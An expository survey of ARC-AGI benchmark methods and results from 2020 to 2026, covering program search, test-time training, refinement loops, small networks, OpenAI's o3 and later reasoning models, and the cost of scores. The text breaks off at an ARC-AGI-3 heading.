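Program synthesis means searching for a program that turns each example input into its output, then running it on the test input. In early systems, people wrote the programs' building blocks by hand. These systems led the 2020 Kaggle contest, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that scores then improved only gradually for several years.

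Johan Sokrates Wind, who won the 2020 contest under the name icecuber, wrote 142 functions that act on grids, such as cutting out an object or mirroring a shape. For each puzzle, his program worked roughly like this:

1. Apply every function to the example inputs and to the test input.
2. Apply the functions again to the results, in chains of up to about four, and throw away duplicates.
3. Look for results, or several results laid on top of one another, that match the example outputs.
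4. Submit the test grids that come from the simplest matches.

The program solved about 21 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within Kaggle's nine-hour limit. It had no training data in the usual sense, but Wind had done some of the learning himself by working through public puzzles by hand to find out which functions were useful.

The search cannot find a rule that needs an operation missing from the library. Long rules are also hard to find, because each extra step multiplies the work, even with duplicates removed. When the 2024 contest began, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was still 33 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024).

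### Thousands of Python programs from a language model

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replaced the hand-written library with Python and the blind search with GPT-4o. A language model that has read a great deal of code tends to propose programs that make some sense for the puzzle, so it wastes far fewer tries. His procedure was:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as text and as an image, along with worked examples of how to reason about other puzzles.
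2. Have it write about 5,000 Python programs.
3. Run each program on the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs.
4. Give the most promising failures back to GPT-4o with the wrong grids they produced, and ask for about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. Let the programs that fit all the examples vote on the answer.

Greenblatt scored about 50 per cent on a sample of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 43 per cent on the semi-private set, under a $10,000 spending limit.

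The check in the third step is what makes so many samples worthwhile. If each program is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $N$ programs is right is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each program has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 8,000 is correct is above 99.9 per cent. At one in 100,000, it falls to about 8 per cent. The puzzle's examples are needed to identify the correct program. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to accuracy, so this method gets expensive quickly.

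Nguyen and Trinh (2026) point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that a program can fit every example and still be wrong on the test grid. In the 2 by 2 sample puzzle described earlier, for instance, a program with one rule per example colour would fit every example. Voting gives some protection, because wrong programs often disagree.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training means adjusting a model's weights (its parameters) on the examples of the puzzle it is being asked to solve. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT published a clear account of the method in late 2024. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters that had already practised on other ARC puzzles. For each new puzzle, they did the following:

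1. Hide the output of one example and treat it as a test. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice puzzles, each with two examples and a known answer.
2. Make many altered copies of the practice puzzles by rotating or reflecting the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples.
3. Train a small set of extra parameters on the copies, and discard them before the next puzzle.
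4. Predict the answer for several altered versions of the real test grid, undo each alteration, and take a vote.

There are eight ways to rotate or reflect a grid and 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colours while keeping the background fixed, so one practice puzzle has about 2.9 million possible copies. The copies add the prior knowledge that an ARC rule still makes sense after the whole puzzle has been turned or recoloured, though they contain no new examples of the rule. For example, a clockwise quarter turn changes "slide the shapes down" to "slide the shapes left" throughout the puzzle.

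Akyürek and colleagues used test-time training to score 53 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, without the contest's computing limit. In their tests, the model was up to six times as accurate with test-time training as without it. Chollet counted the success of such methods as evidence for his view, although the training may also have helped the model to read the grids.

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, used a similar design and scored 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 set within the contest's limit of 12 hours on a single graphics processor. They added a better way to find and choose answers. A language model writes a grid one cell at a time, and random sampling often produces the same few grids repeatedly. The ARChitects instead followed every continuation whose total probability stayed above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 per cent, at most ten complete grids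 can pass, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

They then scored each surviving grid under several rotated and recoloured views of the puzzle and multiplied the probabilities, because a wrong answer can score well in one view by chance but seldom does in all of them. For example, a candidate with a probability of 0.5 in one view and 0.001 in another scores 0.0005, so it loses to a candidate with 0.2 in both, which scores 0.04.

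Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5 per cent that year with test-time training but did not publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize. ARC Prize noted that scores rose at about the same pace on its other leaderboard, where entrants could use the largest commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget. On ARC-AGI-1, a good way of adapting to each puzzle could make up for a much smaller budget.

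Test-time training has no check equivalent to running a program on the examples. The model may get every practice puzzle right and still produce an answer that breaks the rule in one corner of the grid. The method also depends on a starting model that has been trained on many similar puzzles.

### Why prediction and programs solve different puzzles

The best evidence that writing a program and predicting the grid directly suit different puzzles came from BARC, a project by Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues. They had a language model write new puzzle generators based on a set of seed programs. They then trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting puzzles, one to write Python and the other to output the answer grid. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, the program writer solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the grid predictor about 43 per cent. Together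 they solved about 57 per cent, because each solved many puzzles that the other missed.

The models had the same design and the same training puzzles, so the difference has to come from the form of the answer. Suppose the rule is to count the red cells and repeat a tile that many times across a large grid. A short Python loop does this exactly on a grid of any size, while a network that predicts the grid has to fill in several hundred cells without a mistake.

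If the rule is instead to erase specks of noise and keep the real shapes, people can usually tell them apart, and a network can learn to do so too. A program needs an exact definition of a speck, and the first few definitions tried will probably fail on some grid. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Programs did better on precise computation and on combining several ideas, while prediction did better when the concept was fuzzy and perceptual.

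The two approaches are also easy to combine. A system can submit a program's answer if that program fits all the examples, and fall back on the predicted grid if no program does.

### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. Greenblatt's fourth step was a small refinement loop. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call refinement loops the defining theme of 2025.

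They use "refinement loop" broadly, to cover rewriting programs, test-time training (which revises the network's weights) and even a reasoning model's correction of its own work as it goes. It would be hard to name a successful ARC method that this definition excludes. The term is more informative when applied to systems that repeatedly rewrite an explicit solution.

Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built a method of this kind in 2025. Both had a commercial language model generate many candidate rules, tested them on the examples, and fed the better ones back to the model for revision until one fitted. Berman's candidates were instructions in plain English, which a language model then carried out on each grid. English is less exact than Python but can express rules that are awkward to code. Pang's candidates were Python programs, and his system built a library of useful ones to guide the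 search.

Berman's system scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 on ARC-AGI-2, and Pang's scored 77.1 and 26.0, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Neither ran under the contest's limits. Pang's system cost an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

In SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a model searches for solutions by writing and revising programs, improves by training on its own attempts, and then searches again. SOAR reached 52 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with openly available models and no hand-written library.

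Chollet and colleagues report that a company called Poetiq raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent by putting a refinement loop around the model. The cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. They add that such a loop still needs a model with enough knowledge of the domain, since revising proposals can't help if none of them is close.

### The 2025 contest and NVARC

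The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2. Each entry had four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of Nvidia won as NVARC, scoring 24.03 per cent on the private set at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53 per cent and MindsAI third with 12.64 per cent.

NVARC used the ARChitects' 2024 approach with much more training data. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the team generated many synthetic puzzles and trained a version of Qwen3, an open language model from China, on 3.26 million examples, including altered copies. The model had at most 4 billion parameters. During the contest run, it trained again on each hidden puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the entry also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network.

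NVIDIA says its model outperforms far larger and more expensive ones. It did outperform many of them, but by early December 2025 the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher, with 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle.

The ARChitects changed their approach halfway through the contest. They had made their scoring step 5.8 times faster, which let them compare candidates under 32 views of each puzzle instead of 8. This got them 16.94 per cent on the leaderboard in August, but the ARChitects (2025) write that they soon realized it would not be enough. They switched to a masked-diffusion model, which starts with a blank answer grid and can fill in the cells in any order, then revise the result. Their final private score was almost the same as the August one, but the change may still have helped, because the two scores came from different puzzles. The leaderboard used the semi-private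 set and the final ranking used the private one.

More synthetic data doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh later trained NVARC's released model further on 1,920 real puzzles, and its average score on the semi-private set in their runs rose from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent. When they added 95,993 synthetic puzzles made from 12,000 distinct rules, the score was 28.61 per cent. The synthetic puzzles may have been too unlike the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10 per cent of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation set, and the input grids were about twice as large.

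### Small networks trained from scratch

All the methods since Greenblatt's used a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Several people have tried to do without one, which makes it much easier to say what information the system started with.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, fewer than a thousandth of the 8 billion in Akyürek's model. It works on the question, its current answer and a set of numbers that serves as scratch paper. The network updates the scratch paper several times using all three, then updates the answer from the scratch paper, and repeats this up to 16 times. This repetition lets a small network do a long calculation. Chollet and colleagues give its scores as 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Both scores come from the public sets, outside the contest's limits.

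They also say that networks of this kind fit their weights to a task "using only examples of that task", but the Tiny Recursive Model trains on the examples of many puzzles together and learns a separate label for each. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), a later analysis, found that the model's accuracy fell to zero when a puzzle's label was blank or wrong. Much of what the model has learned about a rule is apparently tied to the label, so it can't take on a new puzzle without more training.

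CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains on one puzzle at a time. Its network has 76,000 parameters, which start out random. The network learns to reproduce all the grids in the puzzle except the missing answer, and training penalizes it for every bit it needs to do so. If the output grids are mirror images of the inputs, storing the mirroring rule takes far fewer bits than storing each output. A network that has learned this rule will also produce a mirrored answer for the test grid. The method resembles the use of program length in Chollet's formal definition, but it uses ordinary training instead of searching for the shortest program.

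This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they don't come from contamination or practice on similar puzzles, because there wasn't any. The method's only prior knowledge is what Liao and Gu built into the design of the network, such as how it treats directions and colours.

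Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the puzzles as pictures. They placed each grid on a larger canvas and trained a standard image network, using only ARC data, to turn input pictures into output pictures. They then trained the network again on each new puzzle. It reached 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, almost exactly the average for people with two attempts at the public evaluation puzzles. The result supports the view that reading the grids as text had held language models back, and suggests that this level of performance does not require knowledge of language.

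The cheapest of these systems is probably the small Transformer that Mithil Vakde describes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. It trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, another gaming card. The whole run cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Like the Tiny Recursive Model, it learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle. It trains on the training puzzles and the examples of the evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

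Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, the network mostly has to recognize and recombine familiar concepts. That would help explain why such a small model does well on the first test but badly on the second, which combines concepts in more complicated ways.

### AlexNot and a return to symbolic search

AlexNot searches for programs that describe a puzzle's example grids as briefly as possible, without using a neural network. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge, to choose what to try, then runs an evolutionary search for the programs. It outputs a ranked set of programs that a person can read. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present it as a way to find out what deep learning is missing by seeing how far they can get without it.

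AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, equivalent to solving 16 of the 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out the puzzles that brute-force search solved in 2020, so AlexNot is doing more than repeating that search.

Case and Danger call this score "on par with" the top three in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The cost comparison is fair, but the scores come from different puzzles. This score comes from the public puzzles, which anyone writing pattern-matchers can study, while MindsAI scored 12.64 per cent on a private set that no entrant could see.

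They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, and concluded that the combination beats either one alone. The BARC results make this plausible, but NVARC alone might occasionally score 31.53, because identical runs of its model in Nguyen and Trinh's tests varied by about two points (one standard deviation) around an average of 28.96.

### The contest results of December 2026

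ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as "Fields Model", scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, compared with NVARC's 24.03 per cent a year earlier. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 per cent and shared a bonus of $150,000. The company Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the Grand Prize.

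Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the Grand Prize went to the best written account of a solution, which judges scored on six criteria, and was no longer simply a reward for reaching 85 per cent. Chen's system had to run offline. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best commercial model had a score of 95.8 per cent on the semi-private set in November.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains how Chen's system works, which pretrained models it started from or how much synthetic data it used. The code is open, so other researchers can find out, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better way of adapting to each puzzle.

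For another entry, Nguyen and Trinh tried three open models on the contest's four L4 processors. The first was NVARC's small model, which averaged 33.06 per cent on the semi-private set with more training and better scheduling. The second was Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize had measured it at 42.36 per cent with no time limit, so a general model that fitted on the contest's hardware could already do much better than the 2025 winner.

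The difficulty was the 12-hour limit, in which the hardware could generate about 21 million tokens, or 62,000 for each test grid. That was enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two. Nguyen and Trinh's first version scored 26.81 per cent. They then capped the length of the reasoning, gave every grid a first attempt before any got a second, and had the model write a Python program after each answer and check it on the examples. The score rose to 44.03 per cent, mostly because of these changes rather than extra training.

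Their best result, 56.67 per cent, came from a model with 125 billion parameters, of which only 6 billion are active for each token. The model consists largely of small sub-networks called experts. Nguyen and Trinh deleted the experts that seemed least useful for the job, reducing the number in each layer from 512 to 296. This freed memory, which let the model work on more puzzles at once. The model also had a tool for checking programs.

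Open reasoning models probably explain a good part of the rise from 24 to 91 per cent across the two contests. But the winners' methods must somehow account for the gap of almost 35 points between Nguyen and Trinh's best score and Chen's, though these scores come from different hidden sets.

| System | Parameters | Outside data | Cost per puzzle | Score and test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind (2020) | None | Hand-written functions | – | About 21%, ARC-AGI-1 hidden |
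| Greenblatt (2024) | Undisclosed | GPT-4o's pretraining | – | 43%, ARC-AGI-1 semi-private |
| Akyürek and colleagues (2024) | 8 billion | Pretraining, practice puzzles | – | 53%, ARC-AGI-1 public |
| NVARC (2025) | Up to 4 billion | Pretraining, synthetic puzzles | $0.20 | 24.03%, ARC-AGI-2 private |
| Poetiq (2025) | Undisclosed | Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining | $31 | 54%, ARC-AGI-2 semi-private |
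| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | Other ARC-type puzzles | – | 45%, ARC-AGI-1 public; 8%, ARC-AGI-2 public |
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | None | 20 minutes on a gaming card | 20%, ARC-AGI-1 public |
| Hu and colleagues | – | Other ARC puzzles | – | 60.4%, ARC-AGI-1 |
| Vakde | – | Other ARC puzzles | Under $0.002 | 44%, ARC-AGI-1 public |
| AlexNot (2026) | None | Hand-written pattern-matchers | $0.000035 | 13.33%, ARC-AGI-2 public |
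| Nguyen and Trinh | 125 billion before deletions | Pretraining | – | 56.67%, ARC-AGI-2 semi-private |
| Chen (2026) | – | – | – | 91.25%, ARC-AGI-2 private |

A less prominent result may be more informative than Chen's. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, the Tiny Recursive Model had scored about 8 per cent on the public puzzles, and NVARC had won the contest with a language model some 50 times larger. A model trained from scratch hasn't absorbed knowledge from the internet, but it may have practised on millions of synthetic puzzles, and people disagree about whether that counts as gaining skill through the sheer amount of training rather than through efficient learning.

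## OpenAI's o3 and the reasoning models that followed

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3, a new reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent on the same 100 puzzles earlier that year.

In his report for the foundation, Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough". In June he had argued that language models could not assemble new programs for unfamiliar problems, but he now thought o3 could. He didn't consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

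### The December 2024 test

ARC Prize ran the test at two settings OpenAI chose. The model made 6 separate attempts, called samples, at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other.

| Puzzles | Samples | Score | Tokens | Estimated cost | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $27 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
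| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $8,880 | $22 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

A semi-private puzzle took 1.3 minutes in the cheaper setting and 13.8 minutes in the more expensive one, so many of its 1,024 samples must have run in parallel.

People average about 60 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts, so o3 beat the average person even in the cheaper setting. Its best semi-private score also passed the 85 per cent required for the Grand Prize, though o3 wasn't eligible for the contest. ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated by then. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81 per cent on the private set.

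The dollar figures are rough, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 and ARC Prize had to borrow the price of some other model. It has done so three times:

- In December 2024 ARC Prize put the cheaper public run at $6,677, which works out at about $60 per million tokens. It gave no cost for the expensive setting, but the same price implies about $3,400 per semi-private puzzle.
- In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. That was ten times as high. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported the change as a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle.
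- In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, which gives the $4,560 in the table.

(ARC Prize's own table still lists $66,772 for the cheaper public run. That matches the March 2025 price, so the figure above uses the later one.)

The model and its answers did not change. At the March 2025 price, even the cheaper semi-private run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the public leaderboard where ARC Prize had ranked the model first.

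### What the extra computation bought

On the semi-private set, o3's expensive setting scored 11.8 percentage points higher than its cheaper one and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. At that rate, 100 puzzles would cost about $500, compared with $2,680 for o3 in the cheaper setting and $456,000 in the expensive one.

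Vahdati and colleagues estimate that paying a person to solve a puzzle costs 30 to 60 cents, assuming one or two minutes of work at a median wage. That is probably too low, because people in the H-ARC study spent over four minutes per attempt on the training puzzles. But even at a dollar or two per puzzle, people were far cheaper than o3.

The gain looks better as a reduction in errors, because the extra samples roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed. That share fell from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent on the semi-private set and from 17.2 to 8.5 per cent on the public one. Still, using 172 times as much computation means doubling it about seven and a half times, and each doubling added an average of only 1.6 points on the semi-private set. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling with GPT-4o, although he started from a lower score, where more of the remaining puzzles were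 probably easy enough to solve.

### How o3 worked, and what people guessed

OpenAI published very little about o3. It had said of o1, the model before it, that it trained the model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting a system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o3 on the day of the announcement as a further scaling up of the same approach. Training of this kind goes roughly as follows:

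1. Give a language model a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a mathematics question.
2. Have the model write many chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the chains that reached a correct answer become more likely and the others less likely.
4. Repeat with a great many problems.

If chains that include a check reach the right answer more often, training makes checking more common, so nobody has to tell the model to check its work. Chollet and colleagues quote an example from a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose reasoning partway through a puzzle includes a remark that its solution might break a constraint and a plan to look at the boxes again.

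The second ingredient is running the model many times and combining the results. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* mentions that OpenAI had the testers set the number of samples separately from the depth of reasoning. ARC-AGI-1 accepts only two answers per test grid, so OpenAI needed a way to reduce 1,024 samples to two. It didn't disclose the method, but the obvious one is a vote.

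Suppose a model gets a puzzle right in 30 per cent of its samples, and its wrong answers are all different. With 6 samples, the correct grid has about a 58 per cent chance of appearing at least twice and so winning the vote. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 300 times and almost always wins. But if the model makes the same two mistakes more often than it gets the right answer, taking more samples makes it more likely to fail. This may be why 1,024 samples per puzzle still left an eighth of the puzzles unsolved.

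Chollet's explanation, which he said was speculative, was more elaborate: o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while working on a puzzle, and a second model judged which ones looked promising. He thought the search might be somewhat like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores a tree of possible moves. On this view, a chain of reasoning is a program written in ordinary language, so o3 was doing a kind of program synthesis, an approach he had long recommended.

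The token counts give his suggestion little support. Chollet attributed the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle to the need to explore an enormous number of paths and backtrack from some of them. But the expensive setting used 57 million tokens across 1,024 samples, or about 56,000 per sample, which is about the same as the cheaper setting. Plain repeated sampling would produce this pattern. The model could still have been searching in some sense within each sample, since it can try an idea, drop it and try another in one long chain of reasoning.

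Chollet also saw two weaknesses in o3 compared with the program search he had in mind. The first was that a chain of reasoning can't be run the way a computer runs code, so a model has to judge its quality, and that judgment may be unreliable on unfamiliar problems. That seems right, although a model can at least reread the examples. The second was that o3 depended on reasoning written or labelled by human experts and could not learn to reason by itself, the way AlphaZero had learned to play. This may have been true of o3, but it isn't true of reasoning models in general. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no human reasoning to imitate.

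### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 on 75 per cent of the public training set, which would be 300 puzzles, but gave no further details. ARC Prize disclosed this in its report and said it had not tested a version without the ARC training, so it couldn't tell how much that training had contributed to the score.

Using those puzzles broke no rule, since Chollet had published them for training, and memorizing 300 answers would not have helped much with the hidden ones. But as far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not prepared GPT-4o for ARC in this way. The jump from GPT-4o's 5 per cent to o3's 75.7 per cent therefore reflects both a new kind of model and some practice at the test.

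ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) phrases OpenAI's statement differently, as 75 per cent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, this would be more serious, because three quarters of the 800 public puzzles is 600, and at least 200 of those would have to come from the public evaluation set, on which o3 scored up to 91.5 per cent. The later wording is probably loose, but the semi-private scores are safer to rely on either way.

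### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested, which the foundation now calls o3-preview. The released model could read images, had less test-time compute, and had been tuned further for chat and other products. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are widely available online.

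The released o3 scored 41 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before timing out or failing, and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize refused to put that figure on its leaderboard because o3 tended to answer the easiest puzzles first. By June ARC Prize had a proper result for the high setting, which was lower at 60.8 per cent and cost 50 cents per puzzle.

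That is 15 points below the cheaper December result, but the two models differed in so many other ways that nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference comes from the missing ARC training. According to ARC Prize, ordinary systems using a single chain of reasoning had levelled off at 30 per cent. The model without direct ARC training still scored about twice that, so the 300 training puzzles are unlikely to have been the main reason for o3's success.

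### ARC-AGI-2 from zero to saturation

Chollet predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even with a large budget. The released o3 scored far lower in April 2025, getting 2.9 per cent at a cost of $2.52 per puzzle. When the test launched in March 2025, GPT-4.5 and the smaller reasoning model o3-mini both scored 0, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*.

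In June 2025 the best result on ARC-AGI-2 was 8.6 per cent, from Claude Opus 4. ARC Prize described the test as completely unsolved and took the uniformly poor scores as strong evidence that all the leading reasoning models shared the same limitations.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5, o3-mini | 0% | – |
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
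| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 90.4% | – |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max) | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| November 2026 | Best commercial model | 95.8% | – |

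Vahdati and colleagues list the GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini results. The Opus 4.8 score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and the Opus 5 score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). All the scores from April 2025 onwards are for the semi-private set, where the average person probably scores between 50 and 65 per cent. Models therefore passed the average person around the start of 2026. A score of 95.8 per cent leaves about five of the 120 puzzles unsolved, too few to distinguish between good models.

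Users didn't have to pay more per puzzle to get most of the improvement, although Vahdati and colleagues write that frontier models narrowed the gap between the first test and the second only through cost increases of "orders of magnitude". Four of the models in the table cost between about $1.90 and $2.80 per puzzle, and in order of date they scored 2.9, 8.6, 37.6 and 72.1 per cent. Two dollars may have bought more computation in 2026 than in 2025, so these scores don't prove that the later models used their computation better.

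The survey's other main finding about the two tests is also out of date. It reports that systems of every kind score 2.5 to 3 times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and infers a fundamental limit on their ability to combine rules. Many systems in 2025 did show a gap of that size. But the survey itself lists scores of 90.5 and 54.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, which differ by a factor of only 1.7, and Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first test and 90.4 per cent on the second.

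It is less clear why scores rose so quickly after the middle of 2025, since companies rarely explain what they changed. By December, ARC Prize suspected that ARC material in the training data was helping, though it couldn't tell how much or whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

### Why the foundation plots score against cost

In the same report that announced o3, ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results. o3 had produced two scores 12 points apart using different numbers of samples, and 50 samples would presumably have produced a third. In June 2025 the foundation wrote that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science."

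ARC Prize's leaderboards now plot score against cost per puzzle. A line connects one model's results at different reasoning settings, and the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that these lines typically flatten as the model reasons for longer. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, moving Opus 4.8 from low to medium effort raised its cost from $1.68 to $2.39 and its score by more than nine points, while moving from medium to high cost another 35 cents and added less than half a point. The charts leave out any system that cost more than $10,000 to run, so o3-preview's score of 87.5 per cent does not appear.

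The charts also show when extra computation is wasted. In June 2025, o3-pro cost eight times as much per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle as o3 and scored slightly lower. Chollet and colleagues give a more extreme example. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for much longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle.

Cost per puzzle is a crude measure, however, and ARC Prize introduced it only as a starting point. A price includes the company's profit or subsidy, and o3-preview's estimated cost rose tenfold and then fell by almost 90% without any change in the computation. The measure also leaves out training costs, which may be most of the cost of achieving a high score.

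It also differs from the efficiency in Chollet's definition, which counts experience but not computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* likewise distinguishes the computing resources a system uses from the amount of experience it needs. Every solver of a grid puzzle gets the same few examples, so the chart can't show that one system needed less experience than another. It shows roughly how much computation each system used to make up for whatever it lacked.

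### The 390-fold fall in cost

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. A year earlier, o3-preview had scored 87.5 per cent at $4,560 per puzzle, about 390 times as much. Vahdati and colleagues report this drop in cost but warn that it probably reflects fewer parallel samples more than better reasoning.

They are right about most of the fall. Running o3-preview with 6 samples instead of 1,024 would have cut the cost about 170-fold, to $27, but the score would have been 75.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much and failed under 10 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 24 per cent for o3-preview with 6 samples. Sampling less could therefore account for a factor of about 170 in the 390-fold fall, leaving a further factor of about 2.3 and a much better score. The exact multiple means little because it starts from a borrowed price. With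 the March 2025 estimate, the fall would have been about 2,900-fold.

Costs kept falling after that. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a score of 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents per puzzle. A single o3-preview sample of 56,000 tokens costs about $4.50 at the current estimate. DeepSeek's model solved more puzzles than o3-preview had with 1,024 samples, for roughly a two-hundredth of the price of one sample. Taking fewer samples can't explain this later drop, so the rest must come from cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning or both.

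Vahdati and colleagues had concluded early in 2026 that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. They fitted a line to the systems they surveyed, in which each tenfold increase in cost adds 15 points, and judged from it that reaching human level would be prohibitively expensive. But their survey included an exception, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 84.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at 17 cents per puzzle, less than their lowest estimate of the cost for a person. The line described only the models available at the time, and it shifted within months. The winner of the 2025 contest had scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle, while DeepSeek's model reached 61.4 per cent at 4 cents.

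## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over test software

In ARC-AGI-3, the test from March 2026, the solver plays small games and decides how much information to gather. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also new to the game.

The best model scored half a per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and another reached 100 per cent in November. The second model used a harness (the software around a model) that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. With the foundation's standard harness, the same model scored 70.3 per cent.

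### Games without instructions

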